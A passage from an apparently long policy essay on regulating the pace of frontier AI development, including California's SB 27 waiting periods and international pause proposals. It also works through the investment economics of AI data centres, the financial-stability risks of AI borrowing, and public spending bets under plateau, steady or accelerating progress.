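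*How to pace the US frontier* adds that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers train some of their models on the output of American ones, and a slowdown would leave them with weaker models and methods to copy or steal. The argument is plausible for a company that mainly follows others, but weaker for one that does original research. A two-month delay probably fits within the American lead, but a delay of several years does not.

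Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, so he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Under his plan, if China refused, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and believes careful companies can make the risks very small. They therefore disagree about China mostly because they disagree about how long safety research will take.

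Open models, which anyone can download, raise a similar problem. A waiting period for five companies doesn't stop anyone else from immediately using an open model for AI research. If frontier developers slowed down and open developers did not, the gap of a few months between them would shrink. Days before the pacing letter, several of the companies signed a letter in favour of open models. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign it, and that Amodei denied Anthropic had ever wanted to ban open models but called for action against companies that copy models by training on their output. Such action would make a domestic slowdown more effective and would also protect Anthropic's business.

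An international agreement could deal with both problems, but governments are only beginning to work on one. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Andy Burnham will use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these limits the pace of development directly, but independent checks would still be useful for pacing, because no country will slow down for long if it can't tell whether the others have.

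### Benefits, power and definitions

Slower development also delays benefits. If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, many people would die for each month of delay. A waiting period limits this harm because doctors and drug researchers can use each new model immediately, but it still delays later models. In the steady case above, 12 extra days per generation add up to about four months over five years. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how much danger it would remove, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

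Some people worry that pacing would give officials too much power. From July 2027, SB 27 would let the Office of Emergency Services limit the rate of progress in other ways. The office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Amodei would let the government block the release or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over it, since researchers can't yet measure such risks well. A fixed wait or a compute cap leaves officials less room to favour one company over another.

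Companies can also gain too much power, for example by keeping their best models to themselves. The waiting period in SB 27 counters this by letting customers use a model before the developer's own researchers can. A rule that delayed only public releases would increase the risk, because the developer's researchers could use the model while customers waited.

Vague definitions are a more practical weakness. Amodei's waiting period would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could release a series of small improvements and claim that none of them qualified. SB 27 avoids this by restarting its waiting period whenever the parameters change, but if a developer corrects a safety fault, its researchers must then wait to use the corrected model while they can go on using the faulty one.

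Deciding which uses count as frontier research is also hard. An engineer might ask the new model to repair the software that schedules experiments, or to design a safety test that also shows how to make the model more capable. Lifland and colleagues like the bill's definition but consider it somewhat vague. Regulators could publish examples and revise them, but developers would have to comply with the first version before anyone knew how officials would apply it.

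### Who stands to gain

Anthropic has the most to gain from a limit that applies to everyone, because it is among the leaders and a general slowdown would help it stay there. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the second essay. The company had earlier called for a pause days after confidentially filing to go public, and Scientific American reported that sceptics saw that call as business strategy. However, Anthropic could lose customers because of its training delay, and it is imposing its 14-day wait on itself before any competitor has to follow.

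Critics often call such rules regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the law to keep out new ones. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *RTFB* that California's meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier companies, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This is convincing for small start-ups, but less so for a fast-growing challenger, which would come under the cap just as it was trying to catch up. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed the bill, but an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon has mixed feelings about limiting compute by share.

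Opponents can have commercial motives too. Companies that sell chips or build data centres profit from the race, and a developer that is behind has more to lose from a rule that preserves the current ranking. But SB 27 would not limit total compute, so a developer that bought more chips to serve customers could also increase its research. Chip sellers might therefore lose much less from SB 27 than from a moratorium.

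### Could the limits arrive in time?

The California legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January, less than three months before SB 27's limits are due to begin. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *Analyzing SB 27*, has a median date of May 2027 for AI that can fully automate AI research, and his co-authors' medians fall later that year. If these forecasts are right, even a short delay in passing the bill could make it too late to slow the change it is meant to control. If progress is steady instead, legislators could spend another year fixing the bill's loopholes and lose little.

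Congress may also intervene. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, not yet formally introduced, that would override for three years state laws on developing AI models. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. If Congress passed the draft as written before October 2028, California could lose its limits before anyone had independently checked whether developers were obeying them.

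## What each assumption means for investment

Congress could override California's limits within a year or two, but a company can't recover the money it spent on a data centre that nobody needs. A large data centre takes two to three years to build, so a company that wants more computing power in 2028 or 2029 has to commit to it now. It has to guess what customers will pay, how long they will keep paying and when newer chips will make its own obsolete. All of these guesses depend on the pace of progress.

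### One data centre at three speeds

Investors combine such guesses into a present value, which gives less weight to money that arrives later. At a discount rate of 10%, an income of 110 next year is worth 100 today, and an income of 121 in two years is also worth 100. The gain or loss on a project is:

income in year 1 / 1.1 + income in year 2 / 1.1² + … − cost

In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a data centre costs 100. Income is what remains after electricity, staff and other running costs.

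| Pace | Yearly income | Total income | Present value of income | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 30 for five years | 150 | 114 | +14 |
| Plateau | 18 for eight years | 144 | 96 | −4 |
| Acceleration | 45, 45, then 20 | 110 | 93 | −7 |

On a plateau, competing models become hard to tell apart, so prices fall. The equipment stays useful for longer, and its owner eventually collects almost as much as under steady progress, but too late to avoid a loss. Under acceleration, computing power is extremely valuable for two years, but then customers move to newer equipment. The same data centre loses money in this case too, because its useful life is so short.

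Small changes in these assumptions reverse the results. The data centre would gain 4 under the plateau if it had one more year of income, and lose 5 under steady progress if it had one year less. Under acceleration, it would gain 71 if it could earn 45 a year for five years, which is possible if AI does such valuable work that even old chips are worth running. The rise in chip rents in early 2026 is a sign that old equipment doesn't always lose value when AI improves quickly.

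The plateau figures may be too optimistic, because chips can keep improving even if AI doesn't. If the work chips do per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, chips bought eight years later would do about 24 times as much per dollar, so the owner of the old ones would struggle to keep earning 18.

The discount rate matters as much as the pace.

| Discount rate | Steady progress | Plateau | Acceleration |
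|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +30 | +16 | +1 |
| 10% | +14 | −4 | −7 |
| 12% | +8 | −11 | −10 |

A company with low borrowing costs can withstand being wrong about the pace of progress, but one that pays 12% can't. Building can still be a reasonable bet at 10%. If a plateau and acceleration are equally likely, the project gains on average as long as the chance of steady progress is above about 28%. But an owner who puts in 20 and borrows the other 80 at 10% would lose about a third of their stake under acceleration.

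Companies can also change what they buy. One that expects acceleration could rent chips for short periods and invest in land, buildings and power connections, which the next generation of chips can use. If these assets were still worth 20 after three years, the loss of 7 under acceleration would become a gain of 8.

### What the largest companies are spending

The largest technology companies are spending as if they expect demand for AI to keep growing fast. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings, chips and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was 84% more than a year earlier, and almost as much as they spent in the whole of 2024. They also raised their spending plans for 2026 during the year.

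| Company | Plan for 2026 in January ($ billion) | Plan for 2026 in October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's October figure is $5 billion lower than its July figure, but Fitzgerald attributes the cut to suppliers delivering capacity late, so it isn't a sign of doubt about AI. The totals also include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

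Until 2026, these companies' strong cash flow limited how much they had to borrow, according to the US Federal Reserve's November Financial Stability Report (cited in 樊, *美联储重磅报告*, 2026). The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That is more than double last year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, which credit agencies consider fairly safe.

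The Federal Reserve's figures are higher because they cover more borrowers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such borrowing made up about 31% of investment-grade debt issued by nonfinancial companies this year, up from less than 6% in 2023.

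The Bank of England's late-2025 *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, about half of it funded by outside investors and lenders. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone would spend about $3.7 trillion in five years at their 2026 rate.

### Promises that don't appear as debt

The largest companies have also made more than $3 trillion of commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets as debt. Lichtenberg lists over $1 trillion in leases that haven't started yet and over $2 trillion in other contracts and guarantees at seven companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Oracle. Many of the contracts are take-or-pay, so the company pays for capacity whether or not it uses it.

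A residual value guarantee is a more direct bet on the pace of progress. Suppose a chip maker guarantees that chips bought for 100 will still be worth 40 after three years. If much better chips reduce the old chips' price to 15, the chip maker owes 25. Rapid progress would probably also bring it many new orders, which would help it pay. But in a funding collapse, it would face claims just as its sales were falling.

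Chip makers often give such guarantees so that smaller AI companies can borrow against the chips they buy. They also invest in some of these companies, which then buy their chips. 樊 reports the Federal Reserve's view that this "circular" financing may leave chip makers far more exposed to a downturn than their recorded debts suggest.

The $3 trillion is the undiscounted maximum these promises could cost. A contract to pay 10 a year for 15 years counts as 150, but its present value at a 10% discount rate is 76. Many of the guarantees may never cost anything. The Bank of England's total for hyperscalers is slightly more than $4 trillion, but it includes ordinary debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

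The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that stress in one area is now more likely to spread to another. According to Dow Jones, the Bank thinks the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of future AI revenue. Investors can change their minds quickly. In one week in November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite share index lost more than $4 trillion in value, though prices have partly recovered.

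The Bank found that AI investment had supported global growth and that the British financial system had been resilient, and it didn't predict a plateau. Revenue could also disappoint while models are still improving, if hospitals and offices take ten years to adopt them and lenders expect repayment in five. So an investor needs models to keep improving and customers to adopt them fast enough to meet the repayment schedule.

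### Is it a bubble?

In a bubble, investors pay far more for assets than those assets are likely to earn. The best precedent is the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid much more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, although internet use kept growing. Investors had been right about the technology but had expected it to make money too soon. 樊 reports that the Federal Reserve expects the pace of AI investment to exceed that of the telecoms boom soon.

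There are other signs of a bubble. In late 2025, the Bank of England found American share prices close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble. *Beyond the AI Hype*, an early-2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations, also points to "AI washing", in which companies attach the AI label to products that have little to do with AI. It cites an estimate that OpenAI won't generate more cash than it spends until 2029. Lichtenberg reports that when the Federal Reserve asked 23 market participants about threats to the financial system in the autumn of 2026, 87% named AI, up from 50% in May.

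The case against a bubble is that customers are already paying. In *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Chittum (2026) finds strong demand for AI in the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in one quarter, to $30 billion. Many dot-com companies never had revenue on this scale. 樊 notes that share prices have fallen relative to expected earnings over the past year because analysts raised their forecasts, though the ratio remains high.

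Falling prices support both sides. According to an OpenAI employee quoted by CFG, the price of using AI models fell by 99% in 18 months. Cheaper AI attracts more users, but after a 99% price cut a company has to sell 100 times as much to earn the same revenue.

The four largest spenders would need roughly $190 billion a year after running costs to earn back their planned 2026 spending of about $730 billion in five years with a 10% annual return. They might need less, because buildings last longer than five years and some of the money isn't for AI. If Anthropic's revenue tripled each year from $30 billion, it would pass $190 billion around the end of 2027, although that is before running costs. But two more years of investment at the 2026 level would raise the required income to almost $580 billion a year.

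Current revenue shows that demand is real, but the spending will pay off only if revenue keeps growing fast for several more years. A bubble is most likely among companies that depend entirely on that growth. Alphabet could absorb a bad investment out of its advertising profits, while a data-centre developer with large loans and one customer could not.

### How a fall in investment would slow progress

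Investors' beliefs about AI progress also affect its pace. CFG describes investment, hardware, algorithms and new training methods as four trends that reinforce one another, and warns that a slowdown in investment could disrupt that pace. Spending drives most of the growth in training compute.

Suppose a disappointing model convinces lenders that AI is about to plateau. They charge more interest, which raises a project's discount rate from 10% to 12%. Even if progress continues, the data centre in the example now gains 8 instead of 14, and less promising ones aren't worth building. Developers then have less compute for experiments, so later models improve more slowly. Lenders could mistake this slowdown for proof that they were right about the technology.

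The boom may also be making borrowing more expensive for AI companies. The Bank of England thinks demand for capital from AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates (rates adjusted for inflation) around the world, which would raise borrowing costs for households and governments too.

A crash would not stop progress immediately, because the chips would still exist. In the plateau example, suppose the owner goes bankrupt after two years and somebody buys the data centre for 60. The remaining six years of income are worth about 78 to the buyer, who gains 18, while the original investors lose 19. Cheap fibre helped internet companies in the same way after 2002. Developers could probably keep improving their models for a year or two with existing computers and those about to come into service. Progress would suffer later, because nobody would have ordered the next generation of data centres.

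### What financial supervisors can do

Supervisors can check whether lenders would survive being wrong about the pace of AI, and they don't have to predict that pace to do so. Suppose a lender provides 70 of the data centre's cost of 100 at 8% interest. On a plateau, the data centre earns 18 a year, which covers the 17.5 a year due on a five-year loan. Under acceleration, the income stops after three years, when the owner still owes 31. A three-year loan avoids this, but its payments are 27 a year, more than the data centre earns on a plateau. Changing the length of the loan therefore can't protect the lender against both a plateau and acceleration.

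If the lender provides a smaller loan of 45 over three years, the owner pays about 17.5 a year and can repay it at any of the three speeds. Banking supervisors could encourage smaller loans by requiring banks to hold more capital against larger loans on chips. Some projects would then not go ahead, which would be a loss if progress turns out to be steady.

The Federal Reserve has begun considering different outcomes from AI. In November its chairman, Kevin Warsh, set out three scenarios: widely shared gains, fast growth with job losses, and a fall in share prices (Inquisitr, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses*, 2026). In the third, expected returns fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises (Rugaber, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, 2026). Supervisors should also test what happens if AI improves so fast that the equipment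 backing a loan becomes obsolete, because banks could then lose money even in a growing economy.

They can do this only if they know who has lent to whom. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, utilities and related funds, according to Lichtenberg. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the data-centre debt. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that a lack of transparency about such lending "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts". Supervisors could require companies to report leases and guarantees in a standard form, which would be useful however fast AI progresses.

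Governments also want more lending, and supervisors have to balance that against financial stability. Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026) reports that, alongside its warning, the Bank of England announced lower capital requirements for British banks, which could allow £175 billion of extra lending. The warning and the lower requirements are compatible if British banks are strong enough and have lent little to AI projects, but the change leaves the banks with less capital to absorb losses. According to Dow Jones' *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026), the European Central Bank's vice president, Boris Vujcic, wants more money for start-ups to come from markets instead of banks, and new rules to keep the system stable. More market funding would spread losses among more investors, but it would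 also move more lending to places where supervisors see less.

### Public spending as a bet on pace

Governments don't need a 10% return, because they can count benefits that a company can't sell. But their equipment and training courses still go out of date. The table shows how four kinds of public spending could go wrong.

| Public spending | On a plateau | Under acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Computing centres | The state owns chips that it could have rented cheaply. | The chips are obsolete soon after the centre opens. |
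| Electricity grids | Some lines and substations serve data centres that nobody builds. | New connections arrive years too late. |
| Research grants | Cutting them loses a chance to find the next method. | AI answers the question before the grant ends. |
| Worker training | Little is lost, because the skills stay useful. | Courses teach outdated tools, and displaced workers lack other help. |

**Computing centres.** In early 2025, the European Commission announced "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, so that companies of every size could train very large models. CFG describes the wider InvestAI programme as €50 billion, largely public money, mostly for shared computing on the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory. That is about $52 billion at the exchange rate of the time, which the four largest American spenders now spend in roughly 23 days. The programme can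 therefore give researchers and smaller companies access to computing, but it can't keep Europe at the frontier by scale alone. China's state-funded plan is larger, at one trillion yuan, or about $138 billion.

Britain's plan of January 2025 contains a clearer assumption about pace. The government aimed to expand its public research computing at least 20-fold by 2030, or about 1.8-fold a year, so that researchers could keep up with AI's growing demands. If training compute at the frontier continued to grow fivefold a year, it would increase more than 3,000-fold over the same five years, and the gap between it and Britain's public computing would widen about 150-fold. If frontier compute plateaued instead, British researchers would catch up. The programme makes more sense for testing models and scientific work than for competing with OpenAI.

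India's government approved a programme of more than 10,000 chips in 2024 and also justified it as a way to give start-ups and researchers access. All of these governments can reduce the risk by building the centre first and choosing its chips last. At the current rate of improvement, the same money would buy about 3.3 times as much computing power after three years.

**Electricity grids.** The European Commission estimated in 2023 that the EU's grids would need €584 billion of investment this decade, mainly to connect renewable power and supply electric cars and heating. Most of this investment would still be useful if AI stopped improving. A line built for one group of data centres is riskier, because households may have to pay for it if the data centres never open. Ohio's regulator has put the risk of misjudging AI on the companies that want the power. Large new data centres there must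 pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

**Research grants.** The European Research Council funds researchers' own ideas for up to five years, because nobody can plan where breakthroughs will come from. This assumes that a good question will still be open several years later. If the time horizon of AI doubles every 4.3 months, it doubles about 14 times during a five-year grant, and a mathematician could find that AI has settled the question in the second year. Letting researchers change topic without a new application would avoid most of the waste. Grants are most valuable if private investment collapses, because universities could then keep looking for new methods while companies cut their research teams. Cutting public research budgets at the same time would make a long plateau more likely.

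**Worker training.** In June 2025, the British government and several technology companies set out to train 7.5 million workers in basic AI skills by 2030, and later raised the target to 10 million. They argued that workers who can use AI will be more productive. This assumes that most people will keep their jobs and that the tools of 2030 will resemble today's. These assumptions are reasonable if progress is slow or steady, but in Britain's Transformation Economy scenario, only half of displaced workers find new jobs. A short course in using a chatbot would do little for the other half. The government could instead give each worker a training allowance to spend when they need it, so that someone who loses a job in 2029 can choose a course based on the jobs available that year.
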